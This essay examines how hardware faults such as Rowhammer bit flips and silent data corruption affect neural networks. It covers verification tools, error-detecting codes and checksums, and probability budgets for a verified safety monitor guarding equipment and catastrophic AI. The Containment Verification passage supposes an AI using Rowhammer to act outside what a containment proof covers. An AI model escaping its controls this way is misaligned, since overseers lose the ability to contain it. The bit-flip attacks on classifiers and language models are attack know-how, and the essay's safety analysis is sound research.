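Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used Rowhammer to cause real bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. They found eight bits they could flip and used four of them to attack five image classifiers with float16 weights. For each bit, they made up to 50 attempts per classifier, shifting the weights in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result.

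Two of the four bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. Flipping either one reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, and eight attempts were usually enough. The other two lined up with fraction bits, and flipping them never reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points. Earlier researchers had simulated such attacks and found that almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable.

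The GPU's error correction was off during these attacks. Lin and colleagues say that turning it on would have corrected the flips but slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. They found no flips on two other GPUs, including the A100, a data-centre model.

Accidental flips usually do much less harm. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected one random flip per run into three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. Across 13 tasks, the models' average accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. But on one set of yes-or-no questions, flips of the top exponent bit reduced a model's accuracy to 63%, while flips of any other bit left it at 80% or higher. Flipping two bits of a weight instead of one lowered average accuracy by only two more points. Quantised integers were the most resilient format and bfloat16 the least.

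The average effect of bit flips can hide rare but severe failures, which matter more for a safety argument. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. In most trials the flips barely affected the model, but in 26 of them (about 5%) they ruined its ability to predict text. The researchers then found individual flips that could cause the same failure on their own.

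It is less clear which parts of a model are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that early layers tolerated errors well because later layers partly corrected them. They also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, resist memory faults better. But *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that one flip of a random exponent bit in the first five blocks of such a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reduced its accuracy to 6%. A single chosen flip reduced it to zero, even though the model used the damaged part for only about 4% of words. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues' layer test corrupted a temporary result, while a flipped weight stays wrong and an enormous value can overwhelm later correction.

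Larger models withstand many bit flips better than smaller ones. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), 5,000 flips left a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5% accuracy and a 70-billion-parameter model with 58%. But size doesn't protect a model from an attacker who can choose which bit to flip. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that brought both small and large language models close to zero accuracy with one flip. The attack worked in 8-bit integer formats as well as bfloat16, so quantisation helps mainly against accidental flips.

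A simple filter could catch the gibberish that the damaged Qwen model produced, but not hallucinations, in which a model states something false as if it were true. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that hardware errors can also trigger hallucinations.

Most of these experiments flip bits in weights or in the outputs of layers. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) calls this approach coarse-grained and injects errors into individual GPU instructions instead. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* found in simulated circuits that hardware faults can also replace a result with zero or infinity. So although the experiments show which errors are dangerous, an assessor can't simply multiply their results by a chip's failure rate.

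### Errors during training

Hardware can also miscalculate during training. Such errors don't undermine a theorem about the finished network, because the verifier checks the final weights regardless of how they were produced. They matter more for the many models that nobody can verify, where confidence comes from the training process and from tests.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025) trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they silently miscalculated. The software always performed the same operations in the same order, so any difference had to come from the hardware. When they trained models from scratch, the loss, which measures a model's errors on its training data, was almost the same on both kinds of machine, but the weights gradually diverged.

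They also fine-tuned an existing model with 7 billion parameters, and most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. Their answers differed from the healthy model's by no more than reordering the training data would cause. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training for a reading-comprehension task, and the resulting model scored 0%, compared with 91% for the healthy one. An ordinary test would catch that failure, but might miss a change confined to rare inputs.

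Watching the loss does not reliably detect errors. Xia and colleagues injected faults into two small language models and found that the most conspicuous ones often faded as training continued. The most lasting damage came from faults in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to, and these barely affected the loss at first. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) likewise found that training with a permanently defective GPU often looked normal.

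Repeating calculations works better. Xia and colleagues repeat only the most sensitive ones and use checks that need less computation elsewhere, which adds 1.7% to 6.8% to the running time. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao repeat the latest training step whenever an update looks suspicious (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026). They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

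### Proofs that allow for a flipped weight

A verifier can include faults in the theorem, as hardware engineers do with circuits. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) distinguishes an attacker's question, whether any permitted fault makes the network unsafe, from a certifier's task of proving that none does.

One approach is to prove that the property holds if every weight changes by at most ε. In the one-neuron network, the output stays at or below 0.6 as long as each weight changes by at most 0.1. This guarantee suits small errors across many weights, such as those from rounding or analogue chips, but it suits bit flips poorly because a flip can change one weight by a large amount. In the table, 12 of the 16 flips are harmless, but the guarantee covers only five of them.

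*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that directly checks whether a property survives bit flips. For each parameter in turn, it finds a range covering the values that a given number of flips could produce, then calculates the possible outputs. If the result is inconclusive, it divides the range into smaller pieces. If that also fails, it turns the question into an exact optimisation problem. Analysing ranges took about 15 hours of GPU time for a set of 8-bit networks, compared with 488 hours for checking every flip separately.

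Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. They chose 55 pairs of network and safety property in which the property held without faults, and allowed up to one, two or four flips in any one parameter, which made 165 tasks. The tool proved that the property survived the flips in 14 tasks, found a dangerous flip in 133, and reached the one-hour time limit on the other 18.

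The results were better for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each task covered either one image or all images that differed only slightly from it. For a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 130,000 parameters, the tool proved 296 of 360 tasks, found dangerous flips in ten and ran out of time on 54. The first stage took about 12 minutes for a single image and 34 minutes for a range of images.

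Even a failed proof can be useful. For each property, the tool proved an average of at least 98% of the ACAS Xu networks' parameters safe. Engineers could store extra copies of the rest, which would take much less memory than copying the whole network.

These proofs allow for errors in only one parameter at a time. A network with 130,000 parameters has over 8 billion pairs of parameters, so Zhang and colleagues leave simultaneous errors to future work. They also exclude floating-point networks, arguing that attackers can almost always defeat them, so there would be little to prove. The fault model covers stored weights and biases but not the step sizes, the results passed between layers, or the control logic. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a GPU that skips a layer, even if every weight is correct.

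A language model with 70 billion parameters is over 500,000 times as large as the digit network. A larger model has more parameters to check, and each check takes longer, so the work might grow with the square of the size. If so, analysing one input would take millions of years of GPU time. Faster hardware and better methods could reduce this greatly, but engineers would still have to define what to prove. They can write down precisely when an aircraft should turn left, but nobody has a comparable definition of a safe answer to an arbitrary question.

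### Catching the fault instead

Detecting a wrong weight is often easier than proving that the network tolerates it. A language model with 7 billion bfloat16 weights occupies 112 billion bits. If these flipped as often as bits in the Trikarenos chip at ground level, one bit would flip about every 64 hours, and the top exponent bit of some weight would flip about every six weeks. GPUs use a different type of memory, so the real rate may be very different, but a model this large needs protected memory.

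*SANAI* (2026) describes a way to embed an error-detecting code in a network's weights. Any two valid blocks of data differ in at least five bits, so up to four flips in a block can't produce another valid block. If the hardware checks each block before using it, the original theorem about the network still applies unless five or more bits in one block flip, or the fault is somewhere other than the stored weights. This works for networks of any size because the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's behaviour. However, a second code design in the same paper could not detect flipped sign bits.

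Arithmetic needs a different check. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a table of inputs A by a table of weights W, and for exact arithmetic

(sum of the rows of A) × W = sum of the rows of (A × W)

For example, if the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the weights are 5 and 6, the outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The rows of A add up to (4, 6), and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a fault changes 39 to 47, the totals no longer match. This check takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. But if a weight was already wrong in memory, both totals use the wrong value and still agree, so this checksum can't replace a code on the stored weights. *ReaLM* (2025), which applies checksums to language models, therefore assumes that the data arrives from memory intact.

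Floating-point rounding makes a checksum's two totals differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so engineers have to ignore small differences. In simulations, Huang and colleagues prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults by checking less than a third of the matrix arithmetic. Ma and colleagues, however, found that checksums did not reliably detect errors on their defective machines. Their result is more relevant to silent corruption because the faults were real.

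Huang and colleagues also tried generating a model's first word twice and comparing the results. This caught 82% of the harmful faults in their tests and made users wait 3.4% longer for the first word. The check would reduce the rate of undetected harmful errors by a factor of five or six, which is useful for a chatbot but a small gain for a system that needs a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour.

A range check is simpler still. The calculation that verifies a network also gives limits for each neuron, so a value outside them by more than a small rounding allowance means there is a fault or the input is outside the verified region. This check would catch an output of 10^38 but miss a wrong value within the limits. If the safety property is itself a limit on the output, checking the output is enough. A small program on separate hardware could reject any output above 0.6, regardless of any changes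 to the network's weights. That program would be a monitor like the one in the running example, and a proof about it would not need to involve the network.

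## How do the terms add up for one verified monitor?

Suppose the monitor in the running example has two identical processors, either of which can cut the power. Both run the same verified program, and technicians test them every 1,000 hours. A demand is a disturbance, such as a stopped cooling pump, that becomes dangerous unless the controller or the monitor deals with it. The calculation needs these inputs:

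| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The proof or specification is wrong | 2.1 × 10^-4 | Judged |
| The processor has an undiscovered design bug that the program can trigger | 10^-4 | Assumed |
| Both processors have broken down | 2.5 × 10^-6 per demand | Measured failure rate, judged beta factor |
| The controller fails | 10^-4 per demand | Measured |
| One cause defeats both controller and monitor | 10^-6 per demand | Assumed |
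| Frequency of demands | One per 10,000 hours | Assumed |

A measured input is one that engineers can get by counting failures. A judged input is an expert's estimate, like those Rushby gave for the ways a finished proof can mislead. An assumed input has no direct evidence and is included only so that the calculation can be done. All the values are illustrative and don't come from a real monitor.

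### The monitor by itself

A monitor with a wrong specification or a design bug might still work on most demands, but the calculation pessimistically assumes that it always fails. Its pfd is then at most

2.1 × 10^-4 + 10^-4 + 2.5 × 10^-6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^-4

The first two terms make up more than 99% of the total. If the owner bought processors that broke down a tenth as often, the last term would fall to 2.5 × 10^-7, but the total would fall by only 0.7%. The second processor makes the hardware 20 times as reliable, but without it the total would be only 15% higher, at 3.6 × 10^-4. Manufacturing defects would add less than 2 × 10^-6 if 3.5 in 100,000 processors were defective, as Alibaba's tests suggest, and 5% of the defects affected both processors.

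If the three problems overlapped as much as possible, the probability of at least one would still be 2.1 × 10^-4, so dependence can lower the result by at most a third.

In a longer argument, adding doubts can be far too pessimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend it for general use. In their example, assessors had 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in the three steps of an argument about taking a dangerous AI function out of service. The doubts add up to more than 100%, which leaves no confidence. But adding does expose a weak step, which some other methods hide. Graydon and Holloway examined one method in which confidence that a system was safe fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence in its list of hazards fell from 99.9% to 0.01%.

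### Adding the controller

The monitor has to act only when the controller fails. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most

10^-4 × 3.1 × 10^-4 = 3.1 × 10^-8

The product rule supports this for a wrong proof or a design bug, but not for a cause that strikes both parts during operation, such as a fire. With the assumed shared cause, the total is

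10^-6 + 3.1 × 10^-8 ≈ 1.03 × 10^-6

The shared cause now accounts for 97% of the total. A value of 10^-6 for the shared cause means that one controller failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the monitor. This may be optimistic, because the British limit of 10^-5 for common-cause claims would correspond to one in ten.

Suppose an AI system replaces the controller, and its developer can justify a pfd of only 10^-2. By the rule of three, this requires about 300 realistic demands without a failure, compared with 30,000 for 10^-4. The product rises to 3.1 × 10^-6 and the total to about 4.1 × 10^-6. Making the controller's pfd 100 times higher therefore makes the total only about four times higher, provided that the shared cause stays the same and the AI's failures are independent of the monitor's flaws.

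The developer might prefer to make a stronger claim with less confidence, a choice that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show what such a claim is worth. If an expert has a doubt x that the pfd is below y, the worst case is that the system always fails when the claim is wrong. The probability of failure on a random demand is then at most

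x + y − xy

A claim of 10^-4 with 99% confidence gives 0.0101, so it supports no more than a claim of 10^-2 held with near certainty.

### Per demand and per hour

To get an hourly rate, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the probability per demand by the rate of demands. At one demand per 10,000 hours, the system with the conventional controller has a rate of

1.03 × 10^-6 × 10^-4 ≈ 10^-10 per hour

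The system's hourly failure rate is a tenth of aviation's limit of 10^-9 per flight hour. Comparing 1.03 × 10^-6, which is a probability per demand, directly with that limit would make the system look a thousand times too dangerous. That conclusion would be correct if the same equipment faced one demand per hour, because its failure rate would then be 10^-6 per hour.

The conversion also assumes that disturbances come from outside. If the controller itself can drive the equipment past a limit, Littlewood and Rushby use its failure rate instead of the demand rate. A controller that did this once in 10,000 hours would give 3.1 × 10^-8 per hour even without a shared cause, 300 times the previous result. This controller's 10^-4 is per hour and the previous controller's is per demand, although an engineer could loosely call both "a failure probability of 10^-4".

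### Changing the uncertain inputs

The table shows what happens if the weakest inputs are wrong by a factor of ten:

| Change | Monitor alone | With conventional controller | With AI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 1.03 × 10^-6 | 4.1 × 10^-6 |
| Proof and design-bug terms ten times lower | 3.4 × 10^-5 | 1.00 × 10^-6 | 1.3 × 10^-6 |
| Proof and design-bug terms ten times higher | 3.1 × 10^-3 | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 3.2 × 10^-5 |
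| Shared cause ten times lower | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 3.2 × 10^-6 |
| Shared cause ten times higher | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 1.3 × 10^-5 |

Random breakdowns are a minor part of the monitor's risk in every row. Even in the second row, where they matter most, cutting the processors' breakdown rate to a tenth would reduce the monitor's total by only 7%. With the conventional controller, the shared cause accounts for at least three quarters of the total in every row.

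The estimate that the AI system is four times as likely to fail as the conventional one is much less robust. Across the table, that ratio ranges from 1.3 to 25. It is also uncertain whether a better proof would help, because the monitor's flaws contribute three quarters of the AI system's total in the first row but only a quarter in the last.

A factor of ten may be too small. For a large commercial processor, the earlier illustration put the chance of a design bug that the program could trigger at up to 2%, which is 200 times the value in this budget. An assessor might also have a 1% doubt about the whole argument for the monitor, though nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure. If the argument were wrong and the monitor therefore useless, the total with the conventional controller would only double, to 2 × 10^-6, because that controller rarely fails. With the AI controller, the total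 would rise 25-fold, to about 10^-4.

### Can a measured rate and a degree of belief be added?

A critic can object that adding 2.5 × 10^-6 to 2.1 × 10^-4 gives a number with no clear meaning, because the first is how often pairs of processors would be found broken and the second is how unsure somebody is about one proof. Nobody should expect 1,000 monitors running the same program on the same type of chip to miss one demand in 3,200, since a dangerous flaw would be in all of them or in none.

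Industry practice is inconsistent on this point. Bloomfield and colleagues note that IEC 61508 rejects quantified reliability for software in one part but discusses statistical testing of software in two others.

Bayesians reply that both numbers are degrees of belief. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) quotes the risk researcher Apostolakis: "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." It also quotes Winkler, who argues that even a probability based on frequencies depends on subjective assumptions. For instance, an engineer who applies a measured rate of 100 FIT to the monitor's processors assumes that they resemble the tested chips.

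A degree of belief can be defined as a fair price for a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 million if a certain problem exists. At the probabilities above, a ticket on a wrong proof or specification is worth $210, one on a design bug $100, and one on broken processors $2.50. However the assessor arrived at these prices, a ticket that pays $1 million if at least one of the problems exists can't be worth more than the three tickets together, which is $312.50.

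*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example from a passenger's point of view. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10^-7 per flight, but the other 10% have one of 10^-2. A passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it accepts a risk of about 10^-3. This is the right number for deciding whether to board, even though no model has that accident rate.

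This reply justifies the addition, but it doesn't make the judged inputs accurate. Even honest best guesses may be too low, because the sum should use the average of the values an assessor considers possible, and a few very high values can raise that average a lot. Suppose an assessor's middle estimate for the proof term is 2.1 × 10^-4, with 95% confidence that the right value is within a factor of ten either way. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice in reactor safety studies, the average is about twice the middle estimate.

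Bloomfield and colleagues saw this effect when they asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a nuclear research project. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its pfd was below 10^-2, but their beliefs implied an average pfd of about 10^-2.

### What stays outside the sum

If every probability is a degree of belief, an assessor could also add a probability of tampering. Bloomfield and colleagues compare people who reject probabilities for security because attackers act intentionally with those who once denied that software reliability meant anything. But the earlier estimates of the probability of successful tampering differed by a factor of 10,000, so none of them is useful here.

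The monitor's pfd is therefore at most 3.1 × 10^-4 on the stated condition that nobody stronger than the design-basis threat tampers with it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition in an assurance case a sideclaim. An assessor still has to decide whether to believe it. If the assessor has 99.9% confidence in the condition, the remaining doubt of 10^-3 is about three times the monitor's total pfd.

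The budget also leaves out the sensors and the power switch, which need their own terms. It doesn't count unnecessary shutdowns either. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this monitor did what its designers required, and that the choice of what to monitor can matter far more than whether the monitor is perfect.

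### What the decision maker needs to see

Often one person calculates the total and another decides whether to run the equipment. Flage and colleagues therefore want analysts to report the knowledge behind a probability along with the number, since equal probabilities can rest on very different evidence. They also discuss using intervals instead of single values, but note that experts may find it no easier to agree on two limits than on one number.

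Numbers can mislead a decision maker who doesn't know where they came from. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster, in which engineers were seriously concerned about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

For the monitor, the list of inputs and the table of changes are more useful than the total. They show the owner that more reliable processors would be a poor investment, and that the first question for the analyst is why the shared-cause figure is 10^-6 and not 10^-5.

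## Could such a budget be justified when an AI failure would be catastrophic?

The monitor discussed so far guards equipment that might kill a few people. A similar monitor could guard an AI system whose failure might kill millions, or everyone. Its owner would add up the same terms, but the sum would have to fit a much smaller budget, and the owner could not correct an underestimate after a failure.

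### How small would the number have to be?

In June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested that existential risks from AI, meaning human extinction or the end of civilisation as we know it, might require "exceptional assurance such as 10^-12". They put fatal accidents in aircraft and cars at 10^-9 on the same scale, so 10^-12 is a thousand times stricter. They call these figures speculative, because the right values depend on how many systems people deploy, how people use them and what harm they could cause.

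The total risk depends heavily on the number of systems. If 10^-12 is a rate per hour, like aviation's limit, one AI system running for ten years would have about a 9 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe. A million such systems would together have about an 8% chance.

It is therefore safer to choose a total for the whole world and divide it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show one way to choose it. If decision makers would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a project, and the disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability must be at most

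1,000 / (6.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^-7

The 1,000 deaths are only an illustration, and the limit would be stricter if it counted the loss of all future generations.

Suppose the total is 10^-7, all of it is available for random hardware failures, and each system depends on one chip rated at 100 FIT. The table shows how exposure changes what each chip may contribute:

| Deployment | Catastrophes each chip may cause per hour | Share of the chip's failures that may end in catastrophe |
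|---|---|---|
| 1 system for 1 year | 1.1 × 10^-11 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 1 system for 10 years | 1.1 × 10^-12 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 1,000 systems for 10 years | 1.1 × 10^-15 | 1 in 88 million |
| 1 million systems for 10 years | 1.1 × 10^-18 | 1 in 88 billion |

The second row happens to match Bloomfield and Rushby's figure. A designer can approach such values only by adding backups, so that a chip failure rarely leads to harm.

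If the specification is wrong, it is wrong for every copy, so the limit for that flaw is 10^-7 in every row. But the monitor in the previous section had a pfd of 3.1 × 10^-4, nearly all of it from shared flaws of this kind. Even if there were only a 1% chance that the AI would ever do something catastrophic unless stopped, multiplying that chance by the pfd would give about 3 × 10^-6, or 30 times the limit.

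### Thresholds for AI

Regulators in other industries publish limits for rare disasters, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys some of them. For example, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10^-6. American rules for rocket launches once set a limit of 30 × 10^-6 for each of three dangers, such as falling debris, and later set a single limit of 10^-4 for all three together. The paper points out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer dangers or a shorter period. It discusses how to set limits for AI but doesn't propose a number.

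Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition includes a severity but no probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the same gap in one developer's policy, which mentions thousands of deaths or injuries but gives no probability for any specific risk.

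Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls these a proxy for risk, since they don't express how likely or severe the harm would be. Some are also vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a threshold that identifies a real concern but is hard to enforce consistently.

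In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to convert such wording into expected harm. As in the earlier formula for tampering, they multiply attempts, chance of success and harm, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative priors.

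Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. They don't estimate harm from AI systems that automate AI research, which they link to loss of human control, and instead propose a break in the trend of AI progress as the threshold. So their method produces a number for cybercrime, where data are plentiful, but not for the danger closest to the one Bloomfield and Rushby had in mind.

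### The case for a budget

The argument for a numerical budget has four premises: somebody can state a tolerable total probability of catastrophe, and engineers can list its possible causes, put an upper limit on the probability of each, and combine those limits. If all four hold, the owner can compare the combined limit with the tolerable total and decide whether to run the system.

One objection is that no engineer or company has the right to decide what total is tolerable for such a budget. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. What people tolerate also depends on the technology. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although about 3,200 people die on German roads each year. An extinction risk falls on everybody,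 including people who gain nothing from the AI.

Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a system. If companies state a limit on that risk beforehand, they can't adjust it later to fit the estimate. This is a good reason to state a total, but it doesn't justify any particular one. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the total.

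The premise that the budget lists every cause of failure is hard to defend for general-purpose AI, because nobody knows everything people will use it for or everything it might do. An engineer can avoid part of the problem by listing the ways the AI can affect the world instead of the reasons it might cause harm. *Containment Verification* (2026) takes this approach with a machine-checked proof that covers any action the AI might choose. However, its list of trusted components includes the verifier and compiler but no processor. An AI that could flip bits with Rowhammer might affect the world in a way that such a proof leaves out. The budget therefore still needs a term for unlisted causes, and no one has a good way to estimate it.

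By the rule of three, showing a rate of 10^-12 per hour would require running a million systems for about 340 years without a failure. Supporters of a budget can answer that aircraft makers don't measure 10^-9 per hour directly either. They multiply the probabilities of several independent failures. If three independent barriers each failed once in 10,000 demands, the probability of all three failing together would be 10^-12. But if one in 1,000 of a barrier's failures had a cause that defeated all three, that probability would rise to about 10^-7, and nobody can demonstrate by testing the degree of independence that 10^-12 requires.

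Researchers can do better in a narrow setting. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a verifier that certifies part of a robot's range of possible inputs. With a stated probability, at most a stated share of the certified part is unsafe, and a shield takes over for all other inputs. The researchers use these numbers to derive an upper limit on how often the robot violates its safety rule. This method requires a rule that engineers can define exactly, and they don't have one for most of what a general-purpose AI does.

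The union bound from the first section justifies adding the limits, but each limit holds only if the argument behind it is correct. An assessor calculating the probability of a catastrophe must therefore include the chance that an argument is mistaken.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues make this objection precise. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

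P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if its own reasoning is sound. Suppose this is 10^-12, there is a 10^-4 chance that the argument is flawed, and a catastrophe has a probability of 10^-2 if it is. Then

P(X) = 10^-12 × 0.9999 + 10^-2 × 10^-4 ≈ 10^-6

The possibility of a flaw adds a million times as much to the total risk as the calculated risk does. If engineers improved the hardware until the calculated risk was 10^-15, the total risk would still be 10^-6.

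The table shows this contribution for other values:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Catastrophe 10% likely if flawed | Catastrophe 1% likely if flawed | Catastrophe 0.01% likely if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 10^-6 |
| 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 10^-8 |
| 10^-6 | 10^-7 | 10^-8 | 10^-10 |

Even the lowest value is 100 times Bloomfield and Rushby's figure.

A 10^-4 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues therefore consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess. None of these rates comes from safety cases, and a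 team with a proof checker should make fewer mistakes.

A proof checker deals with only some of the possible flaws, however. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory T, its model M of the situation and its calculations C, all of which have to be adequate:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

For the monitor, C includes the proof and the arithmetic of the fault tree, while M includes the processor model, the fault model and the list of causes. Machine checking can bring the chance of an error in C close to zero without improving M. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

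Physicists have made a similar mistake in arguing that an experiment would not destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, an influential analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year, relying partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or visible stars. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected argument gave a smaller upper limit, 10^-12 per year, but experts had still missed a serious flaw in an argument on which they thought the planet's survival might depend.

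### Four replies to Ord and colleagues

When a report gives a risk of 10^-12, doubt about the report raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary probabilities, doubt can move the estimate in either direction, since a flawed argument could also have overstated the risk.

Another reply is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can completely rule out that even dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems equally likely to cause disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. A related worry is Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by describing an enormous but very improbable harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

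Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could also be flawed, and they calculate how this affects the estimate. Suppose a report gives a probability of 10^-9, their method gives 10^-6, and there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report should be taken at face value. The combined estimate is still about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's figure.

The most useful objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could make a dangerous project acceptable. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. The safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments about black holes. It argued that they would evaporate at once, and that any stable ones would probably lack the electrical properties needed to make them dangerous. Its third argument was that, even if both claims were wrong, old dense stars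 have survived natural collisions that would have destroyed them if such black holes could quickly consume the Earth.

In the worked example, a second argument with a 10^-3 chance of being flawed would reduce the result from 10^-6 to 10^-9 if the flaws were independent. But two arguments can share a mistake, and if 1% of the flaws in the first also defeated the second, the result would be about 1.1 × 10^-8. For a monitored AI system, an argument based on the proof and one based on tests of the finished equipment would probably share fewer mistakes than two proofs based on the same specification.

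Some physicists have cited probabilities far below 10^-12. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Such a number measures how strong the argument is if it is sound, but the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger that the number is useless as an estimate of the risk.

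### Learning from failures

The same objection applies to aviation, where engineers also make mistakes in safety arguments. Aircraft makers can tolerate this because they discover many of the mistakes before anyone dies. Aircraft must be designed so that no single failure causes a catastrophe, so a fault usually appears first as an incident that the crew survives. Investigators find the cause, and regulators order repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which this process makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. The aircraft also fly in well-studied conditions, with trained pilots.

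An AI system that could cause a catastrophe might also have smaller failures first, and developers could learn from those. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents of the same kind. How much this helps depends on how many different faults there are. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat an example from Koopman in which two systems each have one serious failure per million demands:

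| | System with few faults | System with many faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each fault appears | Once in 100 million demands | Once in 100 billion demands |
| Faults seen after a billion demands | Nearly all | About 1% |

Repairing every observed fault would make the first system almost perfect but would barely change the second. Bloomfield and Rushby expect large language models to resemble the second system.

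Another problem with bootstrapping from a small fleet's clean record is that an extinction would leave no later users to benefit from the risk the early ones took. As with the collider argument, people can only ever observe a record without an extinction, so such a record is weaker evidence of safety than ten years without a plane crash.

Resilience, the ability to recover after a failure, also helps less. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for many harms from AI but say it isn't directly applicable when the harm is irreversible. They suggest using the same methods for early warnings and near misses, so that people can step in before a system becomes dangerous. A monitor that records every shutdown and the reason for it would provide some evidence of these warnings and near misses.

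### Would "guaranteed safe AI" provide the number?

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think quantitative guarantees are possible and necessary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* combines the world model described in the first section with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces the guarantee. The guarantee is meant to cover the AI together with its hardware and software. Ideally, the public would decide how much risk to accept.

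The proposal compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but with better theory the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This supports the value of theory, though engineers also learned from the collapses, and 0.4% is still far higher than 10^-12.

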